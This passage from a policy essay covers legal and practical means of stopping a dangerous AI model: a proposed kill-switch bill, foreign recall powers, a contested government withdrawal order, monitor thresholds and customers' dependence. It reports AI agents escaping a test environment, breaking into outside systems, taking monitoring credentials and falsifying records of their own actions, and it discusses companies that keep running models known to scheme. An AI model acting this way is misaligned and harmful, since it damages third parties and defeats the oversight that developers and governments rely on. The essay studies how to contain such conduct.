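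A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government would then verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic work. Verification matters because even an honest company can make a mistake, as OpenAI did in July when it forgot one checkpoint.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force is sensible against a hostile model, which could do enormous damage in five days, but it is hard on a company that has done nothing wrong, especially since the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

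Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would still take in more each day than it paid in fines. The government could also ask a court to step in. A more worrying clause excuses violations that result from a technical defect, provided the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. An off switch that doesn't work is a technical defect, so a shutdown as incomplete as OpenAI's, which took ten days to finish, might draw no fine.

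### Whether the July intrusion would have counted

*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an August opinion piece, uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue for the bill, but the bill might not have covered that attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so its drafters can't have had the case in mind.

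OpenAI would probably be a covered company because it sells GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents, though, ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to anyone, and the company could argue that the bill concerns only products. The more natural reading is that once a company is covered, the bill also covers any of its research models that were expensive enough, because whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of developing it. But the bill would not apply to a developer that kept all its models for its own use.

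The agents' conduct fits the definitions fairly well. They created administrator accounts, took credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool and falsified some records of their own actions. OpenAI might reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that a scorer isn't a monitoring mechanism.

The bill's exclusion for anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" is the harder problem, because the agents were taking a hacking test. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, which these agents had left. It doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could describe the whole episode as a structured test that went wrong. The Secretary could answer that nobody had made Hugging Face's servers part of any test. Neither reading is certain, and an official who wasn't sure might wait for legal advice while the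 agents kept running.

This problem extends beyond one case. According to the same opinion piece, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests after the attack and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had broken into outside companies. An outside supplier had given the models internet access they shouldn't have had. Developers test their models' most dangerous abilities, so some of the most serious early incidents will begin in tests. Congress could solve the problem by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

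Even if the attack had counted, the order might have come too late to help. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, six days after it stopped the last checkpoint. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report within seven days, which would have given the government two days to act before OpenAI stopped that checkpoint.

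### Stopping powers outside the United States

Several other governments have such powers, although none designed them mainly for a model that has turned against its operators. Perez's survey covers the ones in this table.

| Power | Who may use it | When | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: withdraw or recall an AI system | National market regulators | They find that the system presents a risk | The operator may get up to 15 working days to act first |
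| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | European Commission | At its discretion | It concerns models on the market |
| South Korea: emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Nobody has to build the shutdown mechanism |
| China: suspend a service | Several regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Its main purpose is controlling content |
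| Vietnam: suspend or recall a system | Government agencies | After a serious incident | It generally requires an incident first |

The EU's AI Act is the most elaborate of these laws. It requires companies to build "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, so that the person overseeing one can halt it with a stop button or similar control. An organisation using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But no public authority may operate the stop control, and a hospital that stops using a system can't stop it anywhere else. Regulators can order a recall, which can include disabling a system already in use. The longest deadline they can set is 15 working days, or three weeks, which is longer than the whole July affair, from the first day of the attack to the last checkpoint.

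The Commission's power over general-purpose models is closer to what a recall of Fable 5 would need. A company that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A research model that its developer has never put on the market cannot be withdrawn from it.

South Korea's short clause is better than the American bill in one respect, because it lets officials act before harm happens. A company must comply with a request unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown function, so an agency might demand that a company use one it never built. The clause also gives the power to every central agency without designating a lead agency. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to carry out such a shutdown.

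China is extending its established general emergency system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. It also recommended automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

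This is guidance for companies, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. They compare such commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A stop order is like a fire escape because it is used once a danger has appeared. The Chinese rules in Perez's survey provide for stop orders mainly against services that break the law. A 2026 measure on humanlike chatbots also requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records.

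### What American law allows now

The United States has no federal law that lets an official halt a running AI model because it is dangerous. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, but neither state's law specifies what that authority should do next. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. It would have been useful for OpenAI to have met that requirement before July 2026.

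Congress is considering broader proposals. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares a revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. None of these bills was law by December 4, 2026.

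### The case against a public switch

In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a kill switch wouldn't stop such an AI and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and they would prefer rules on testing, security and resilience. They are right that an order to a company is useless once the company has lost control of its servers. But a stop order is best used much earlier, while the company's own controls still work, and good testing doesn't remove the need for one.

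An attacker who could forge a stop order for a widely used model could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match its owner's.

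The *AI Kill Switch Act* avoids the worst version of this problem because it gives the government no switch of its own. The Secretary sends an order and the company's staff carry it out. An attacker would have to deceive those staff or break into controls that large developers already have, such as the ones Anthropic used in June.

Officials can also be wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and replaced it with one that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order against every model that resembled a defector would invite the same criticism. It might be easier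 to defend, because models trained on one another's outputs can share a fault in a way that separate oil rigs don't. But officials would still need evidence for each model.

### Export controls as a stop order

The June directive shows why people worry about political misuse of the power to order a shutdown, and why many of the directive's critics still want the government to have that power.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was plausible. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, and had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. But customers never receive the weights, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use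 of American online software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to cover such use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also expresses doubt that access to a model counts as releasing controlled technology.

Officials may have used a rule about foreigners to force a complete withdrawal of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Dario Amodei and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the report, Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

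The choice of target also raised suspicion. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Courts have since divided over that label, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). In August a court in California found one version of it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another. Rozenshtein noted that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials also refused to exempt Britain, whose AI Security Institute helps test Anthropic's models.

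None of this proves that the order was retaliation. Several companies had contacted officials, who first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. But the government published no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous, so outsiders had no good way to tell an honest mistake from retaliation.

A competent reviewer could have seen that the evidence was weak. According to Katie Moussouris, whom Mowshowitz quotes, Amazon's researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems, the researchers told it to "fix this code" and turned the result into test scripts through several manual steps. Mowshowitz suspects that the finding became more alarming as it passed between nontechnical executives and officials, although accounts of who called whom conflict.

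Mowshowitz nonetheless believes the White House "absolutely needs" the ability to have a model like Fable taken offline for a good reason, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable first and argued afterwards. Amodei had written days before the order that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* also supports government oversight that others can review, but criticises officials for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument".

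A badly judged order harms others besides the company that receives it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the withdrawal hurt security teams that were using these models for defence. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users abroad, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Some businesses signed backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States or began using open-weight models. The next American stop order probably can't reach the models these businesses turned to.

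### Safeguards for a stop order

Perez would allow emergency orders against cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure, as well as developers, when they are necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. In return, each order would have to:

- identify the activity it stops and disturb other users as little as possible
- state the government's reasons
- expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary
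- specify what must be true before the system returns, and who certifies it

The companies involved would have a plan beforehand, a way to check that an order is genuine, and access to a prompt review. Perez also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to examine models and challenge a developer's findings, so that officials don't have to rely on the developer or its competitors. The *AI Kill Switch Act* provides for review and requires a report to Congress. It has no expiry date or conditions for bringing a model back, and its orders don't extend to separate companies that merely supply the servers.

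In June, officials could have issued a narrow, carefully reasoned order that made Anthropic block the one technique in Amazon's report and left Mythos 5 available to defenders. That kind of order would work badly against a hostile model, because officials would need to stop the model completely and fast, and writing down good reasons takes time. A sensible law might therefore let officials order a complete stop of perhaps 72 hours on thin evidence, and require an independent technical assessment for anything longer. Under that rule, the order of Friday, June 12 would have lapsed on Monday evening unless somebody qualified had read Amazon's report and agreed with it.

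## Whether a recall would be used when people depend on the model

A government may have the legal power to stop a dangerous model, and the developer may have controls that work, yet both may leave the model running because too much depends on it. Fable 5 had been in use for three days when Anthropic withdrew it. A model that had run a country's customer service, payrolls and software maintenance for three years would be much harder to withdraw. Customers would have lost the staff who used to do the work, or would never have hired any. Rivals would be ready to take the developer's customers, and in a war the enemy would gain while the model was off. These pressures are greatest when the model is most capable, which is also when a defection would be most dangerous.

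### How dependence raises the threshold

In the earlier example, stopping a model cost $2 billion against a possible loss of $500 billion, which gave a threshold of 0.4%. Suppose that after several years of growing use, stopping costs $50 billion. The threshold rises to 50 ÷ 500, or 10%, but an alarm from the same monitor is still only 7.4% likely to be real. Stopping would cost $50 billion to avert an expected loss of $37 billion, so the developer should keep the model running.

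A monitor with fewer false alarms can make up for this, because each alarm is then more credible. The table uses the earlier assumptions that 0.1% of cases are real defections and that the monitor catches 80% of them.

| Cost of stopping | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.4% | 20% |
| $20 billion | 4% | 1.9% |
| $50 billion | 10% | 0.7% |
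| $200 billion | 40% | 0.1% |

These amounts are invented, and the averted loss might grow too, since a model that does more of an economy's work can do more damage to it. If the loss and the cost both rose 25-fold, the threshold would stay at 0.4%. But a model embedded in thousands of systems is harder to remove cleanly, so stopping it may avert a smaller share of the harm. People also immediately notice the cost of stopping it, in failed orders and idle staff, while the averted loss is an estimate that someone involved in the decision will dispute.

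The financial case for a recall is weaker for the developer. Suppose it would bear 10% of the $50 billion cost, through lost sales and penalties, and 1% of the $500 billion loss. Both shares are $5 billion, so the developer would break even on a recall only if it were certain that the alarm was real.

### Keeping a model its developer distrusts

Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that companies won't necessarily stop using their AIs even after catching them trying to escape. If other developers are running dangerous AIs, and a company's own model could greatly reduce that danger, even a responsible company might decide that a model it knows to be scheming is worth the risk. A company might also keep using such a model without a good reason.

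Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these was happening, since every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. Five companies could each keep using a model they distrust because of the other four. Redwood Research therefore proposes a minimum standard that would take part of the decision away from the company. When a company first finds that one of its production models is scheming, it should say so publicly and halt almost all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It should resume using one only if independent safety experts with no conflict of interest believe that this is the company's best way to reduce risk. Redwood guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't behave this responsibly.

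A company might also be tempted to look for the cause of the defection, train a new version with a fix and release it. Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable observer might still put the chance that the new version is scheming at around 60%, six times the threshold in the $50 billion example. But the company would have a plausible explanation of what went wrong and customers asking when the service would return, so releasing the repaired version would probably be easier to defend in a meeting than a long shutdown.

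### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025), and users objected strongly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He later promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

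OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. By then it had given its newer models more of the qualities people missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI had no safety reason to keep GPT-4o withdrawn in August, so its reversal is weak evidence that protest would defeat a real recall. The reversal is still worrying because it took so little dependence. Some subscribers, who already had access to a newer model, got a large company to change course in a day. Hospitals and banks would have stronger arguments and more legal resources. OpenAI had also rolled back an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model too flattering. If people defend a model because it pleases them, the models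 with the most defenders may not be trustworthy.

A promise to give plenty of notice before withdrawing a model is also risky unless it has an exception for emergencies. Without one, a developer that had to recall a model overnight would break its word to the users most likely to complain.

### What happened when AI services stopped

How much people use AI is easier to measure than what they would lose without it. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google by October 2024, and Dario Amodei put the share at Anthropic at between 70% and 90% in September 2025. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted about 7.8 million changes to software on GitHub that credited Claude as a co-author, made by 185,517 people over 13 months. All these figures are probably higher now. But someone who uses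 a model every day may lose very little if another one is nearly as good.

The June recall made it possible to measure that loss. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Developers on GitHub propose changes as "pull requests", which somebody merges into the project if they are good enough. Of the Fable 5 group's Claude-assisted pull requests, 82% named Fable 5 in those three days, and 75% named Opus 4.8 during the suspension.

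Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. The developers also didn't slow down during the suspension, when each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

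Merging is a crude measure of useful work. In Hua's sample, programmers merged 95% of their own pull requests, and most merges took less than half an hour. Almost everything got merged with either model, so a better model could hardly have raised the merge rate. Still, this is good evidence that a withdrawal disrupts programmers' work little when the same company has a close substitute running. After Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 27% of the group's Claude-assisted pull requests, perhaps partly because subscribers soon had to pay separately for it.

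Ordinary outages test what happens when people have less choice. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected reports of failures at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025 and compared them with automated trading on the blockchain Ethereum, whose public record includes both new trading programs and their trades. When Anthropic's or OpenAI's services for programmers failed for eight hours, about a third fewer operators than usual released a new trading program that day. A similar dip occurred two days later, and over four days the shortfall was about 15%. Most kinds of trading by existing programs continued at the normal rate, but liquidations, in which a trader repays someone's debt and takes the collateral, were less common during outages. Wu could not establish why.

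The disruption from a recall would probably be similarly uneven, and smaller as a result, because software the model had already written would keep running. If the model was hostile, somebody would still have to check that software.

Investors seem to have come to rely on ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong estimates in *Generative AI and the stock market* that the fall was roughly 10% of average volume across eight outages between February and August 2023. The fall began about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, which suggests that investors were using it to digest news rather than to place trades.

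*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined how Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 affected programmers. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), without ChatGPT, experienced programmers were about as productive and less experienced ones produced more and better work. But the ban was short, and some people may have used VPNs to get round it.

Outages are also much shorter than a recall is likely to be. Wu's main set contains 709 failures at model developers, each lasting between an hour and a day, with an average of 3.6 hours. People can put off most work for an afternoon, but if a recall lasted two months, they would have to find another way to do it. Their ability to do that would depend partly on what they still knew how to do.

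### Skills that people lose or never learn

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes "deskilling", in which people lose an ability, from "never-skilling", in which they never acquire it. Never-skilling is the bigger problem for a recall several years from now. An experienced accountant can go back to checking accounts by hand, though slowly at first, but someone who has only ever supervised a model won't know how.

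The clearest figures in that review come from nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48% higher than other students, but their exam results were 17% lower once they lost access. In other experiments, 1,222 people worked on short arithmetic and reading tasks, and some lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes. Those people then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this result probably has more to do with effort than with skill.

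Professionals may lose skills too. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which continuous exposure to AI assistance substantially reduced doctors' ability to examine the digestive system with a camera. Other research found no such loss. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse in a follow-up exercise without it, and those with less education did slightly better. Wu cites research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

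People can evidently keep good routines they learned from an assistant after losing access to it, but they retain less if they let it do their thinking. Most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks, so nobody knows how ten years of heavy use would affect a profession.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to work for four days without language models. They put tasks off, abandoned some and accepted lower standards in others. They had also underestimated how long their work would take. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. Some participants asked other people for help and found it more useful than the model's. The participants were chosen for their dependence, so the study can't show how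 common such difficulties are.

### A customer that does not want a recall

Most customers would merely be unhappy about a recall, but the US military has objected to a supplier having that kind of control at all. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

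The Pentagon regarded Claude as a threat to national security but still allowed up to six months to stop using it, a sign of how much dependence on the model had already grown.

The government argued in court in May that the military couldn't rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). At the same time, it was trying to work out how to adopt Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the government's exclusion of Anthropic 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

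The court was considering deliberate interference by a supplier, not an emergency recall. But a developer needs much the same controls for both, since each requires the ability to change the model, refuse requests or shut it off. A military buyer could easily conclude that it should run the weights on its own machines and give the developer no access to them. Suppliers that want defence contracts would then have a reason to offer models they can't recall. The industry association CCIA calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

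The government objects to a company holding the off switch rather than to shutdowns in general, since officials themselves forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. As a compromise, the military could hold its own switch and promise to use it if there is evidence of a defection, without having to use it whenever a supplier disapproves of a mission. The developer would have to report any defection it found in other copies of the model. Independent assessors with security clearance could judge whether the evidence met the agreed conditions for a shutdown, so that neither side had to trust the other's motives.

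This arrangement would be weakest in a war. A commander who stops the model may lose a battle, and the enemy may be running a similar model with the same fault. Paul Christiano expected a correlated failure to come during such a crisis. Forces would find it easier to stop the model if they had practised fighting without it, and they also need that practice in case an enemy disables it.

### Stopping part of the work first

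Developers have sometimes accepted the losses that come with stopping. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic withdrew its best public model when the government ordered it to. Anthropic also gave up defence work rather than drop its two restrictions, so developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. But the losses in these cases were a short delay, a product that was three days old and the business of one large customer. No developer has yet had to withdraw an established model that most of its customers depended on.

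The developer may not have to withdraw the model from all its work at once. Suppose a tenth of that work, such as running servers, writing security software and training new models, accounts for 60% of the loss that stopping would avert. Stopping only that tenth costs $5 billion and averts $300 billion in losses, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a defection is above 1.7%. The alarm with a 7.4% chance of being real again exceeds this threshold. Stopping the rest would cost $45 billion and avert the other $200 billion, so its threshold is 22.5%. The developer should leave the rest running unless the investigation makes a defection look at least that likely.

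Partial withdrawal works only if the developer can keep the two kinds of work apart. In July, OpenAI's agents began in a test environment and ended up with administrator access to other systems, so a copy meant to answer customers' questions might also reach systems it wasn't meant to use. Partial withdrawal suits an alarm that is probably false. Once people have confirmed an attack, the chance of a real defection is well above either threshold, and the developer should withdraw the model completely.

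Customers can also lower the cost of a complete stop by preparing for one. In the $50 billion example, an alarm that is 7.4% likely to be real justifies a complete stop if it would cost less than $37 billion, so preparation would need to reduce customers' losses by only a little over a quarter.

### Switching to another model

Two days after the June recall, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked what would happen to a company's critical processes if a model disappeared with 48 hours' notice or less. Its *Who pulls the plug* (2026) advises companies to find out where they depend on one supplier and what their contracts entitle them to, since most AI contracts let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations. The firm expects regulators to ask banks and hospitals about this. The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* raises the same worry, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory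 Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests a backup system that can switch immediately to another model.

Many companies are partway to having a backup model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, commonly used several models at once. However, a company that uses one model for translation and another for programming depends on both, and neither is a backup until somebody has tested it on the other's job.

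Customers can easily lose work in progress when they switch to a substitute model. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026) tested 750 switches from a failed service to a substitute. Ordinary systems kept the service running but passed on almost none of the earlier conversation, while a system designed to forward the history preserved it in 99.2% of cases. Customers want the history forwarded in an outage, but forwarding it after a defection could be dangerous, because the substitute would read everything the suspect model had written, including any hidden instructions. Customers therefore need to be able to switch with or without the history, and to know which option to use.

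### Suppliers that fail together

A second supplier helps most if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Two suppliers that rent from the same cloud can fail for the same reason. In Wu's registry, 27% of the failures with a stated cause began at a cloud company the AI service depended on, though that percentage is uncertain because 95% of status reports gave no cause. Connected products add to the problem. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage broke Claude's link to Microsoft 365, and McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*, reported that Claude itself then developed a separate fault while Microsoft's outage continued.

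A customer can avoid suppliers that share a cloud by asking where each one runs its models, but it is much harder to find out whether two models share a flaw that could lead both to defect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of having to withdraw its model in a given year. If the withdrawals are independent, the customer has a 0.25% chance of losing both in the same year. If the models may share a flaw, so that when one is withdrawn there is a 40% chance that the other must be too, the chance of losing both rises to 5% × 40%, or 2%, which is eight times as high. Even then, the second supplier is still available in six out of ten cases in which the first is not, so paying for it may well be sensible, although it would be almost useless in a correlated defection.

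A second supplier matters more if companies follow Redwood Research's minimum standard, because a developer that halted every model of similar or greater capability might also have to stop its own close substitute. If Fable 5 had defected in June, Anthropic might have had to stop Opus 4.8 too, leaving customers to choose between a much weaker model and a competitor's.

Customers who plan to switch to a competitor during a recall might find that it doesn't have room for them. Suppose three suppliers each do a third of the work and use 80% of their computing capacity. If one withdraws its model, the other two can each raise their output by a quarter, which leaves about 17% of the total work undone. Customers who have reserved capacity will be fine, but the rest will have to compete for what is left.

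Relying on one model can also do harm while the model is running normally. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to argue that investors who consult the same AI behave more alike, which creates a risk for the market as a whole. Spreading work across genuinely different models reduces both that risk and the disruption a recall would cause.

### Practising without the model

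People and ordinary software are the only backup that doesn't depend on another AI model being sound. Keeping enough staff to do everything by hand would lose most of the benefit of using AI. An organisation can instead choose the few jobs that can't wait, such as giving patients their medicines or paying wages, and have people do a share of that work every week. Managers looking for savings will be tempted to cut these staff after a few years without an incident.

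A rehearsed outage tests whether these arrangements work. The organisation switches the model off on an ordinary working day, sees which tasks stop and measures how long the others take. The participants in Oh and colleagues' study did this on a small scale and discovered that they had handed over some core tasks of their professions.

Many companies would rationally choose not to rehearse working without the model. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day without it, and a recall would last 30 days. Suppose also that two days of rehearsal a year, costing $2 million, would reduce the loss in a recall from $30 million to $12 million. The rehearsals pay for themselves only if the chance of a recall is above 11% a year, and few managers would put it that high. But rehearsals also benefit everyone else, because each customer that can manage without the model makes it easier for the developer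 or a regulator to stop the model. That is a good argument for requiring rehearsals in industries such as banking and health care, perhaps one department at a time to keep the cost down.

Rehearsals would also improve the estimate of how much damage a shutdown would do, which is otherwise close to a guess. In an emergency, somebody will insist that switching off the model would be ruinous. If the company had recently worked without it for two days, its managers could check that claim against what happened.
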